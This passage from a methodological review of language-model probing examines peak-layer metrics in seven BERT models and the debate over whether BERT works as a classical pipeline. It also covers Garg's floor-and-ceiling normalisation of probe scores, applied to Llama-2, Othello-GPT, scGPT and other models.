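EMI and EMI-BL always peak at the same layers as LCP and LBP, because dividing every gain by the same total doesn't change which is largest. The average EMI shares, in per cent, are:

| Layers | MFT | Non-MFT | Parent | Grandparent |
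|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| 1 to 3 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 67.1 | 61.5 |

The global metrics place all four tasks in the middle of the network, while the local ones place them in the first two or three layers. On average, more than 60% of each task's gains occur by layer 3. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features most useful for these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

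Averages can hide disagreement, so the next table counts how many of the seven models follow the expected order, tie or reverse it:

| Ranking rule | Non-MFT later than MFT: yes, tie, no | Grandparent later than parent: yes, tie, no |
|---|---|---|
| GBP peak | 7, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 1 |
| GCP peak | 3, 0, 4 | 3, 3, 1 |
| LBP peak | 0, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 2 |
| LCP peak | 0, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 2 |
| EMI share, layer 1 | 2, 0, 5 | 4, 1, 2 |
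| EMI share, layers 1 and 2 | 3, 0, 4 | 6, 0, 1 |
| EMI share, layers 1 to 3 | 4, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 2 |

The hypothesis about tags holds in every model under GBP. Under GCP it holds on average, but only by 0.3 layers, and it fails in most models. Both local metrics give the opposite order. The hypothesis about syntax holds on average under GBP, GCP and all three EMI shares, but the local peaks don't support it.

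Conditioning on layer 0 moves the average peak 3.7 layers deeper for MFT cases, but only 1.4 layers deeper for non-MFT cases. As in RoBERTa, a likely reason is that word identity becomes harder to read in the upper layers. The difference is also evidence against the suggestion that non-MFT cases cause the late GCP peaks. In five of the seven models, all except the Czech and Turkish ones, the GCP curve falls more steeply in the upper layers for non-MFT cases than for MFT cases.

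Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude from the local metrics that information about non-MFT cases emerges earlier than information about MFT cases. This is true on average in the first layer or two, but there are two reasons to doubt that we can learn much from it about how BERT uses context.

MFT cases, where a word has its most frequent tag, are an odd test of context. If a probe on layer 0 had learned every word's most frequent tag, it would get all these cases right, and no higher layer could do better. Higher layers can improve only on words whose usual tag the layer 0 probe failed to learn, and there are probably many of those with just 1,000 training sentences. So the gains for MFT cases largely measure how well a layer makes up for tags the layer 0 probe didn't learn, whereas the gains for non-MFT cases measure how well it overrides a word's usual tag.

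The bias from clipping can also make MFT cases look later than they are, because their gains are smaller. By layers 1 to 3, the average difference between MFT and non-MFT cases has fallen to 0.8 points, and its direction is due to the Swedish and German models, where the non-MFT share is 31 and 28 points higher. Four of the other five models follow the expected order.

Kunz and Kuhlmann compare tasks only within each pair because the pairs differ in form, but a traditional pipeline would handle all four in the order MFT, non-MFT, parent, grandparent. The average GBP peaks follow this order, except that non-MFT cases and parents tie. Under GCP, both syntactic tasks peak on average before both kinds of tag. Conditioning also changed the order of tasks in RoBERTa, where it moved coarse part of speech from the earliest peak to the latest.

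### The order of the models

The models disagree about where part of speech peaks, and the metrics disagree about how to order the models:

| Model | MFT, GBP | MFT, GCP | Non-MFT, GBP | Non-MFT, GCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| English | 4 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Finnish | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| German | 6 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Swedish | 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Turkish | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

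For MFT cases, the Swedish model peaks at layer 3 on GBP and at layer 11 on GCP. The German model has the deepest peak of the seven on GBP, but the Swedish and English models peak deeper than it on GCP. Of the 21 pairs of models, ten have the same order of peak depth on both metrics, six have opposite orders, and five are tied on at least one metric. Six of the ten pairs with the same order include the Turkish model, which has the earliest peak on both metrics. Among the other six models, four pairs have the same order and six have opposite orders.

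For the syntax tasks, GBP and GCP mostly agree on the peak layer. The parent task peaks at the same layer on both metrics in six of the models, while the Hebrew peak moves from layer 5 to layer 9. For the grandparent task, the peak moves by one layer in English and Swedish and stays the same in the other models. This fits the word-identity explanation, because a word's identity is a weaker clue to its parent's position than to its part of speech.

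The GCP average for tags also depends heavily on the Turkish model, in which non-MFT cases peak eight layers deeper than MFT cases. Without Turkish, the averages become 8.0 for MFT cases and 7.0 for non-MFT cases, which reverses their order. Treating the seven models as a sample gives rough standard errors. On GCP, non-MFT cases peak 0.3 layers deeper on average, with a standard error of 1.6 layers. On GBP, the difference is 2.6 layers with a standard error of 0.5, so that result is much more secure.

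Some of the local peaks are nearly arbitrary. For MFT cases in Czech, LCP peaks at layer 3, which has 37.50% of the emergent information according to the cumulative shares, compared with 37.49% for layer 1. If the peak were at layer 1, the average LCP peak for MFT cases would be 1.9 instead of 2.1.

The shares vary just as much. Layer 1 provides 44% of the emergent information about MFT cases in Finnish, but none in German or Turkish. For parents, it provides 47% in Czech and none in Hebrew, where the first three layers together provide only 27%. Kunz and Kuhlmann say that their results are not robust across models, and that this raises questions about the validity of probing in general.

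### Language, training or noise?

Kunz and Kuhlmann decline to attribute the differences to the languages, because the seven models also differ in training data and some training details, and seven models are too few to separate these influences. They propose training parallel models that differ in only one respect.

De Vries and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by probing both a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT on Dutch. The most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, so something other than the language of the test sentences can move a peak.

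*Shared Doubt* (2026) instead changed the language and kept the model the same. Its probes estimate whether a model's answer is correct, and they learn a weight for each layer. These weights varied 0.49 to 0.84 times as much between the languages of the training data as between random seeds. The ranking of layers by weight was similar across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. Confidence is a very different property from part of speech, so this is only indirect evidence that language matters less than it might seem.

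Language affects some probing results. Li and Subramani used largely the same multilingual models for Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish. Averaged over models, the accuracy of linear probes for a word's base form fell with depth from about 95% to 25% in Turkish, but was still 60% to 80% in the later layers for Russian and Chinese. Accuracy on inflection was also slightly lower in Turkish, at around 80% to 90%. These results might explain why Turkish has the earliest GBP peak for MFT cases in Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment. They can't easily explain the early GCP peak, because GCP restores the word information.

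Noise probably causes at least some of the disagreement. Averaging over ten seeds doesn't remove the error from the sample of sentences, and Kunz and Kuhlmann give no confidence intervals for the peak layers. Noise can shift the peak most where a curve is flat. In RoBERTa, eight layers tied for the highest GCP accuracy on part of speech. If the BERT curves are similarly flat, small errors could explain GCP peaks anywhere between layers 3 and 11.

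Flat curves can't be the whole explanation, because non-MFT cases peak later than MFT cases on GBP in all seven models, which would be unlikely if the peaks were random. The German model also has the deepest peak, or ties for it, on both syntactic tasks under both global metrics, so this information may become readable later in it than in the others. The evidence best supports the view that models differ somewhat in peak depth and that noise exaggerates the differences, especially on GCP.

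### The case against a pipeline in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) proposed in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT works like a traditional pipeline. The main evidence for this idea comes from peak layers and expected layers. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined that study and another from 2019 by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues, who had probed BERT-base on ten tasks and concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

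The peak layers in that experiment were as follows:

| Kind of task | Peak layers |
|---|---|
| Surface, such as sentence length | 3, 4 |
| Syntactic, such as the depth of the syntax tree | 6, 7, 9 |
| Semantic, such as tense or the number of the subject | 6, 7, 9, 9, 12 |

Niu and colleagues measured how well these peaks match the proposed order using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks, so the peaks separate surface tasks from the rest but barely separate syntax from meaning. Some of the labels are doubtful, since tense and number are arguably part of grammar, as Niu and colleagues agree. The peaks also rest on small differences, such as at most 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 for tense.

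Tenney and colleagues' expected layers follow the pipeline much more closely, with a correlation of 0.933 over eight tasks. Niu and colleagues object that averaging layer numbers is a statistical fallacy because the numbers only give an order. This seems too strong, because a layer's number also gives the number of computation steps before it, and an average number of steps has a clear meaning.

Niu and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the tasks late in the pipeline also have gains spread most evenly over the layers. The unevenness of the gains correlates with the pipeline order almost as strongly, at −0.869. Gains spread evenly over the 24 layers of BERT-large would give an expected layer of 12.5, while gains concentrated near the bottom would give a lower one. A task can therefore get a late expected layer even if the network has no late stage that handles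 it. They argue that the data fit equally well with a network that processes all kinds of information in parallel, with semantic information spread more evenly.

The largest single gain in that experiment came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. This agrees with the local peaks that Kunz and Kuhlmann found, even though the two studies used different probes, tasks and baselines. There is thus much stronger evidence that early layers are important for local gains than there is for any order among the tasks.

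Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns for each sentence how much weight to give each layer and word. They ran it on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and kept the results of all 30 passes through the training data. The correlation with the pipeline was 0.503 across all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

The layer with the most weight also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the tasks. For the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. Researchers disagree about whether such weights show what a probe relies on, so GridLoc's account of BERT's layers is not more authoritative than those from other methods. But it gives a second kind of evidence that a single layer number per task leaves out a lot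 of variation.

The pipeline idea still has support. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a growing consensus that language models process syntax before meaning, and partly confirms it in more recent models using geometric methods. A partial separation of syntax and meaning is compatible with the weak correlations that Niu and colleagues found, but neither result justifies assigning each task to its own layer.

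### How uncertain are locations in larger models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT and its relatives, as it does in the field as a whole. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Only 13% of the studies compared models like BERT, which read text in both directions, with models like GPT, which read from left to right.

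A study of eight newer models gives an idea of how uncertain locations can be. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, looked for two boundaries that divide each Llama or Qwen model into three groups of layers. They combined three signals: how much the representations change from one layer to the next, how much the average score of seven linguistic probes changes, and how much the attention patterns change. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. For Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the results were:

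| Boundary | Best estimate | 95% interval | Location by each signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Layer 28 | 3 to 62 | 3, 3 and 4 |
| Upper | Layer 55 | 16 to 76 | 77, 55 and 28 |

Each interval covers about three quarters of the network. In seven of the eight models, both intervals were at least 17 layers wide. Zhang and colleagues attribute the width to gradual transitions rather than a failure of their method. They may be right, but if the transition is gradual, no single layer is the boundary.

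Qwen1.5-14B was the exception, with bootstrap intervals zero and two layers wide. Even so, the three signals placed the lower boundary at layers 2, 9 and 3, and the reported upper boundary, layer 9, lies just outside its own interval of 6 to 8. A narrow bootstrap interval means that one procedure gives stable results on resampled data, but a different procedure could still find a different location.

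These are boundaries between groups of layers, not peaks for particular tasks, so the widths don't apply directly to Kunz and Kuhlmann's results. The same method would work for peaks if a researcher resampled the test sentences, recomputed every layer's score and recorded the best-scoring layer each time.

Studies more often report an interval for each layer's score. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used probes to detect reasoning mistakes in two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. It measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In the smaller model, AUROC peaked at 0.726 at layer 23, with an interval of 0.708 to 0.745 that overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. The peak was also at layer 23 in the larger model, although the layer was selected separately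 for each model.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found even flatter curves. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the AUROC in a LLaMA model and a Qwen model stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three eighths of the depth upwards. For all three properties and all three models, the interval at the layer used in the study overlapped the interval at the best layer.

Two layers can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap. Probes on different layers are tested on the same examples, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the difference between two layers is usually more certain than either score. The best score among many layers also tends to be an overestimate. If twelve layers were equally good and their errors were independent with a standard deviation of σ, the best score would on average be about 1.6σ too high. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that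 use software tools, warns that its intervals for individual layers do not account for this selection, and so provide limited evidence about the reliability of the chosen layer.

When layers score almost the same, the choice of metric can also change which one ranks highest. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* classified parts of speech from a small set of features at layers 2, 15 and 30 of a model. Accuracy was highest at layer 15 (0.87, 0.88 and 0.87, in layer order), but macro F1, which gives rare and common tags equal weight, was highest at layer 30 (0.77, 0.79 and 0.81).

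Small test sets also make the rankings less reliable. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish idioms from ordinary sentences in two models with about a billion parameters each. Accuracy peaked at 97.5% between layers 12 and 16 of Llama-3.2-1B, but at 85% at layer 0 of Gemma-3-1B. They conclude that the models organise linguistic information in fundamentally different ways. But the test set had only 40 sentences, so the 85% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The probes also used only 15 numbers from each vector, chosen for their high variance. Accuracy in Gemma may therefore have declined only because the information moved to other parts of the vector.

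### Locations that hold up better

Broad regions of layers are more reproducible than single layers. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for a truthfulness probe was between 64% and 80% of the way up the model in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labelled examples, using the best layer instead of the last reduced the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085, depending on the model.

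Researchers can also report how many layers show an effect. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested every layer of 13 models for an effect of clause type. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 94% of layers in the median model, and in 63% in the lowest, Gemma-3-1B. Naming only a peak layer would leave out the main finding, which is how widespread the effect is.

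Properties can also keep the same order when their exact positions change. *Where meaning lives* probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. Vectors taken from words in isolation gave curves with later and sharper peaks, while vectors taken from words in sentences gave flat curves that stayed at 80% to 90% of the maximum over much of the network.

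The study therefore also calculated each property's centre of mass, the average layer depth weighted by how far each layer's selectivity exceeds the worst layer's. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences per word, every pair of models ordered the properties similarly, with rank correlations above 0.30 and sometimes above 0.70 for models of the same type. Frequency tended to come early, and concreteness and emotional tone later.

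A centre of mass uses the whole curve, so a tiny change at the peak can't move it by several layers. But it has the same weakness that Niu and colleagues found in the expected layer. It places a property that is equally readable in almost every layer near the middle. The shared order could partly reflect how widely each property is spread across layers, so the full curves are worth plotting next to the averages.

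## Can probe scores be compared between models and datasets?

Kunz and Kuhlmann designed emergent information (EMI) to make tasks comparable, by dividing each layer's gain by the total gain of all layers. But the division hides how large the total is. Suppose two invented models have three contextual layers each, and that conditioning makes no difference, so each layer's gain is simply its rise in accuracy:

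| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total gain | EMI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 71.2% | 71.8% | 72% | 2 points | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| B | 70% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 20 points | 60%, 30%, 10% |

Model B gains ten times as much as model A, but their EMI is identical. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge this trade-off, writing that absolute numbers convey more information while relative ones are easier to compare across tasks. EMI therefore lets us compare where the gains occur, but not how large they are.

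Reporting the totals helps only if the same gain is possible on both datasets. Suppose the two models' scores come from different datasets, and the labels in A's dataset depend so heavily on facts outside the text that no method could exceed 72%. Model A has then made the largest gain possible. If 100% is possible on B's dataset, model B has gained only two thirds of the available 30 points. A fair comparison has to divide by the largest possible gain rather than the actual gain.

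### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes a way to do this. Before looking at any probe scores, the researcher declares a target property *T*, some restricted information *O* and the full information *I* that the model receives, which includes *O*. For part of speech, *O* might be the word by itself and *I* the whole sentence. For properties that are numbers, the method defines two reference points:

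floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(*T* | *O*) is the variance that remains in *T* among cases with the same *O*, and E is the average over all cases. The floor is therefore the highest R² (share of variance explained) that any predictor could reach from the restricted information *O*, and the ceiling is the highest from the full information *I*. A probe can score below the floor, but only a score above it is evidence of anything beyond *O*. No probe's true R² can exceed the ceiling, because the network computes its representation *H* from *I*. This limit is the regression counterpart of the data processing inequality.

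The gap between the two reference points is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

headroom = ceiling − floor

U = (R² of a probe on H − floor) / headroom

This score has the same numerator as baselined probing, so it also penalises a representation for making part of *O* harder to read. Garg's conditional version gives the probe both inputs:

U_cond = (R² of a probe on O and H together − floor) / headroom

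The numerator of U_cond is the conditional probing score with *O* as the baseline. With ideal predictors, U is at most U_cond, which is at most 1. The difference between U_cond and U is the remainder from baselined and conditional probing, divided by the headroom. For categories, such as the state of a square on a board, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

Apart from the ceiling, Garg's method differs from Hewitt and colleagues' mainly in its baseline. They used the model's layer 0, whereas Garg uses a description of the input, which can be the same for every model. This matters when comparing models, because layer 0 depends on how a model splits words into tokens.

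For example, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built primarily for Tamil, used linear probes to identify which of 300 Tamil words a representation came from, using only the word's last token. At layer 0, the probes reached 63% accuracy for Agaram and 69% for Google's Gemma models, the highest possible at that layer because different words can end in the same token. Accuracy then reached its ceiling within two layers in every trained model. If that ceiling is 100%, Agaram gains 37 points over layer 0 and the Gemma models gain 31, but Agaram's gain is larger only because it started lower. Each model recovers all its headroom, so the probe can't distinguish the models, as the study says.

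### How headroom disappears

When there is almost no headroom, even a perfect representation can't score much above the floor. Garg proves that this can happen in two ways. Suppose the target depends on *O* and a hidden variable *Z*, and the full information adds some evidence *X* about *Z*. Headroom is small if the target hardly depends on *Z* (weak target sensitivity), because the floor then rises towards the ceiling. It is also small if *X* contains little information about *Z* (weak identification), because the ceiling then falls towards the floor.

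A simple case shows both. Let T = O + aZ and X = Z + noise, where *O*, *Z* and the noise are independent and *O* and *Z* each have a variance of 1:

| Case | a | Variance of noise | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample headroom | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weak target sensitivity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Weak identification | 1 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

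A probe with an R² of 0.99 in the middle row may have recovered nothing except *O*, while a probe with an R² of 0.505 in the last row has recovered all the available information.

Garg's general results put an upper limit on the headroom in each case:

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

Here L(O) is the maximum rate at which *T* can change with *Z* for a given *O*, *M* is the most that *Z* can change *T*, and I(X; Z | O) is conditional mutual information measured with natural logarithms. If either L(O) or the mutual information is close to zero, the headroom is too, even if the other is large.

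Part-of-speech tagging in ordinary text resembles weak target sensitivity, because most words nearly always have the same tag, so context rarely changes it. Testing the same words in two-word fragments would add weak identification, because the fragments would often omit the context needed to determine the tag.

### A test where the limits are known

Garg tested the method on simulated meta-analyses, where it is possible to calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. A meta-analysis combines estimates of one effect from several studies, in this case 32. The estimates vary partly because of sampling error and partly because the true effect differs between studies. Small transformers received each study's estimate and the variance σᵢ² of its sampling error, and learned to predict the overall effect. They did not receive τ², the variance of the true effect between studies, although the best weight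 for a study depends on it:

weight of study i = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The probes predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The restricted information was the list of sampling variances, and the full information added the estimates, whose spread gives evidence about τ². Garg then changed the data so that sampling error made up most of the variation. For the largest transformer, with 794,000 parameters, the results were:

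| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Exact floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Exact ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe recovered about the same share of the available headroom after the shift as before it, so the lower raw score does not imply a worse representation. The headroom shrank mostly because the ceiling fell, so weak identification was the main cause of the lower score. Probes for τ² gave a similar result. Their floor is always zero, because the sampling variances contain no information about τ², and their ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.40. They recovered 84% of the headroom before the shift and 85% after it.

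Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here. With linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the representation to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 before the shift to 0.31 after it. The headroom, which Garg estimated with the same kind of probe, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at 95%. That share is high partly because the linear ceiling is lower than the exact one. Dividing the same gains by the exact headroom gives about 72% before the shift and 83% after it. The share did not fall with either ceiling, but its value means little unless the reader knows how the researcher set the ceiling.

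Garg attributes the loss of information to the data rather than the representation. This is convincing for the quantities that the probes predicted, but it doesn't mean that the transformer handled the shift well. Its prediction error rose twelvefold, going from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of an ideal method that knows τ². Some of that excess may be unavoidable for a model that has to infer τ², but the probes can't rule out that the transformer also made worse use of what it represented.

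### Equal gains with unequal shares

Garg next applied the method to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. These measurements count molecules of RNA, and the counts for a gene vary between cells for two reasons. One is technical noise, which is greater when the sequencing machine reads fewer molecules per cell (a lower sequencing depth). The other is real biological variation. The target combines both in the same way as the sum of weights in the meta-analyses, and the restricted information is the sequencing depth. The last two columns compare subtracting the floor with dividing by the headroom:

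| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Probe minus floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 52% |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 28% |

The raw scores for the 10k human and 20k donors data are far apart, at 0.81 and 0.57, but the probe recovers similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. Most of the raw difference comes from sequencing depth, which already predicts much of the target in the 10k human data. Subtracting the floor overcorrects for this. It puts the 10k human data, with a gain of 0.21, far behind the 20k donors data and almost level with the breast data, which has a gain of 0.20. But the headroom is only 0.38 for the 10k human data, compared with 0.72 for breast, so the probe recovers twice as large a share of it.

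The shares may be somewhat too low because the probes used only 64 numbers derived from each scGPT representation, whereas the floors and ceilings used all their input features. With that reservation, the results partly support Garg's reading that scGPT represents biological variation beyond sequencing depth.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models. A ceiling can't be calculated for these studies, because predicting where a city is from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible value. To get the floors, Garg trained classifiers and regressors on simple features of the text, such as counts of short letter sequences, using the same training examples as the published probes.

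As Garg explains, headroom above this kind of floor instead measures what the language model adds through computation or through knowledge from its own training. Letter sequences can identify a place name almost completely, so an ideal predictor with unlimited knowledge would do as well from them as from the name. The floor is lower than that ideal score only because the actual predictor has to learn from a limited set of examples.

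Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places, and the dates of people and events, from Llama-2's representations of their names. Garg's comparison uses their published R² for the models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
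| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

The claim holds for places in the world and in the United States, where spelling alone predicts a surprising amount but the probes do much better. For New York City, the larger model's score is within the 95% interval for spelling alone (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's is below it. Many of the city's place names contain a borough or a number that reveals the location. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but a larger model could also just be better at using such clues.

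The published scores can't settle whether Llama-2 has such a map. The New York score is below the floor, but that doesn't rule out a conditional gain, and Garg reports conditional probes only for the meta-analyses and Othello-GPT.

Equal raw scores can be misleading. The smaller model scores 0.79 on both historical figures and entertainment, but recovers 46% of the headroom on historical figures and 75% on entertainment. The entertainment floor is uncertain, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.28, but the share stays between 71% and 78% across that range.

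Normalising never changes which of the two models scores higher on a dataset, because both have the same floor and ceiling there. It also preserves the ranking of one model's layers, including the peak layer, unless the floor or ceiling differs between layers. Garg's method can, however, reorder datasets, tasks or models tested on different data.

### Othello boards, true statements and chatbot users

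For Othello-GPT, the ceiling really is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg used three floors, each of which includes more information than the one before:

| Information in the floor | Floor accuracy | Linear probe, black or white | Nonlinear probe, black or white | Linear probe, mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also the last four moves | 66% | 24% | 68% | 96% |
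| Also who placed each disc and when | 80–81% | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The last three columns give the share of headroom recovered by probes with accuracies of 74%, 89% and 99%. With the relative labels, "mine" and "theirs", the evidence for a linear representation of the board is strong with every floor. With black and white labels, the linear probe appears to recover a third of the headroom above the simplest floor, but it scores below the richest floor. The nonlinear probe still recovers almost half of the headroom above the richest floor, so the network contains information about flipped discs in the absolute encoding, but this linear probe cannot extract it.

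Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in a model's representations separates true statements from false ones. Within most of their datasets, a classifier given only the wording scores close to chance (50%). But the same classifier reaches 97% to 99% on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a high probe score on those statements shows little about the model's representations.

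Probe scores are harder to explain by wording when the training and test datasets differ. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 49%, while the published probes scored 97% on both the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. This is good evidence that the probes find something more general than wording.

That generality has limits. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the clues reverse. The published probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 7% on this test, so it had probably learned something that reverses too. The probe on the larger model scored 55%. Garg doesn't calculate a share in such cases, because a floor far below chance isn't a meaningful starting point.

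The fourth study, by Yida Chen and colleagues in 2024, used probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Their best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Garg's wording classifiers were 92% to 98% accurate, and the accuracy of each of the four probes fell within the 95% interval for the corresponding classifier. The conversations were generated by language models playing users with particular attributes, so the text contained obvious clues by design. When Garg trained the wording classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so the classifiers had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style.

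These scores neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users' attributes. A normalised score is unsuitable when the floor is close to 100%. For example, a second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scored 93% on education against a floor of 97%. Dividing that deficit of about four points by the headroom of about three gives a share of −117%, which is so large mostly because the headroom is small.

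### How much depends on the reference points

A normalised score depends on uncertain estimates of the floor and ceiling as well as on the raw score. For world places, the smaller Llama-2 model's share is 70%. If the true ceiling were 0.95, the share would be 79%. If a better text classifier raised the floor from 0.61 to 0.70, the share would drop to 60%. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive share, but underestimating the floor raises it, so Garg treats the language-model results as approximate. Where researchers estimate the ceiling from data, as with scGPT, underestimating it also makes the share too high.

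The type of predictor also matters. In Othello-GPT, the best available floor is 80%, while the floor from a linear classifier is 76%. Switching from the first to the second changes the linear probe's share for black and white labels from −30% to −7%. Both shares are negative, but the first makes the probe look worse.

For some problems, the choice of baseline makes little difference. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on descriptions of molecules and probed it for two energy levels of their electrons. Across four increasingly detailed baselines, from the chemical elements alone to a rich physical description, the share recovered fell only from 71% to 69% for one energy level and from 86% to 82% for the other. Garg's advice to report a series of baselines is sensible, because nobody can know in advance whether the choice will matter little, as it did for the molecules, or more,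 as it did for Othello.

Other recent studies also use more than one floor. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for a text's authorship with four baselines: letter sequences, word sequences, simple statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the input embeddings. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses probes to identify kinds of reasoning step in a model's written working. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in three models, but the text alone was slightly better for identifying steps that break a problem into parts, because these tend to use stock phrases. Probes can therefore beat the floor overall without beating it on every label.

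A weak baseline can make a probe look much better than it is. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when a language model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word frequencies, but only 0.033 higher than that of a baseline using the model's own uncertainty, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding the model's internal vectors to a combination of other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067. But the uncertainty baseline alone reached 0.727, so the gain over that stronger baseline was only 0.045.

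### Ranking 59 models with Holmes

Some researchers use probes to rank whole models. In *Holmes* (2024), Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues assembled 208 English datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena, from subject–verb agreement to the structure of arguments, and used them to compare 59 language models. They trained linear probes on the last layer of each model, using five random seeds. They scored each dataset by macro F1 if the labels were categories and by correlation with the correct values if they were numbers. They ranked the models by mean winning rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

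This ranking uses raw scores, with no floor or baseline. Garg's normalisation would not change it, because all the models would have the same floor and headroom on a given dataset. Subtracting each model's layer 0 score could change it, because that baseline differs between models. The winning rate also doesn't show the size of a difference, much as EMI doesn't show the size of the total gain, since a win by a thousandth counts as much as a win by 20 points.

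Waldis and colleagues compared their raw scores with selectivity and with compression, a measure from minimum description length probing. Kendall's τ with the raw score was 0.64 for compression and 0.65 for selectivity. They take this as strong evidence that the raw score is reliable, but they calculated the correlations across datasets, after averaging over models. The correlations show that datasets with high raw scores also tend to have high compression and selectivity. They don't show whether each measure would rank the models in the same order. If model A scored slightly below model B on every dataset by macro F1 and slightly above it by compression, the dataset averages could still correlate perfectly. The selectivity check also covered only models with 10 million to 200 million parameters.

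The ranking does seem stable with less data. FlashHolmes, a smaller version, leaves out the licensed datasets and uses only one thirty-second of the training examples. Waldis and colleagues estimate that this usually moves a model by no more than about one or two places. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which compares small, large and compressed language models. But stability with less data doesn't imply stability under another metric, and Waldis and colleagues don't report a ranking by compression, selectivity or conditional probing.

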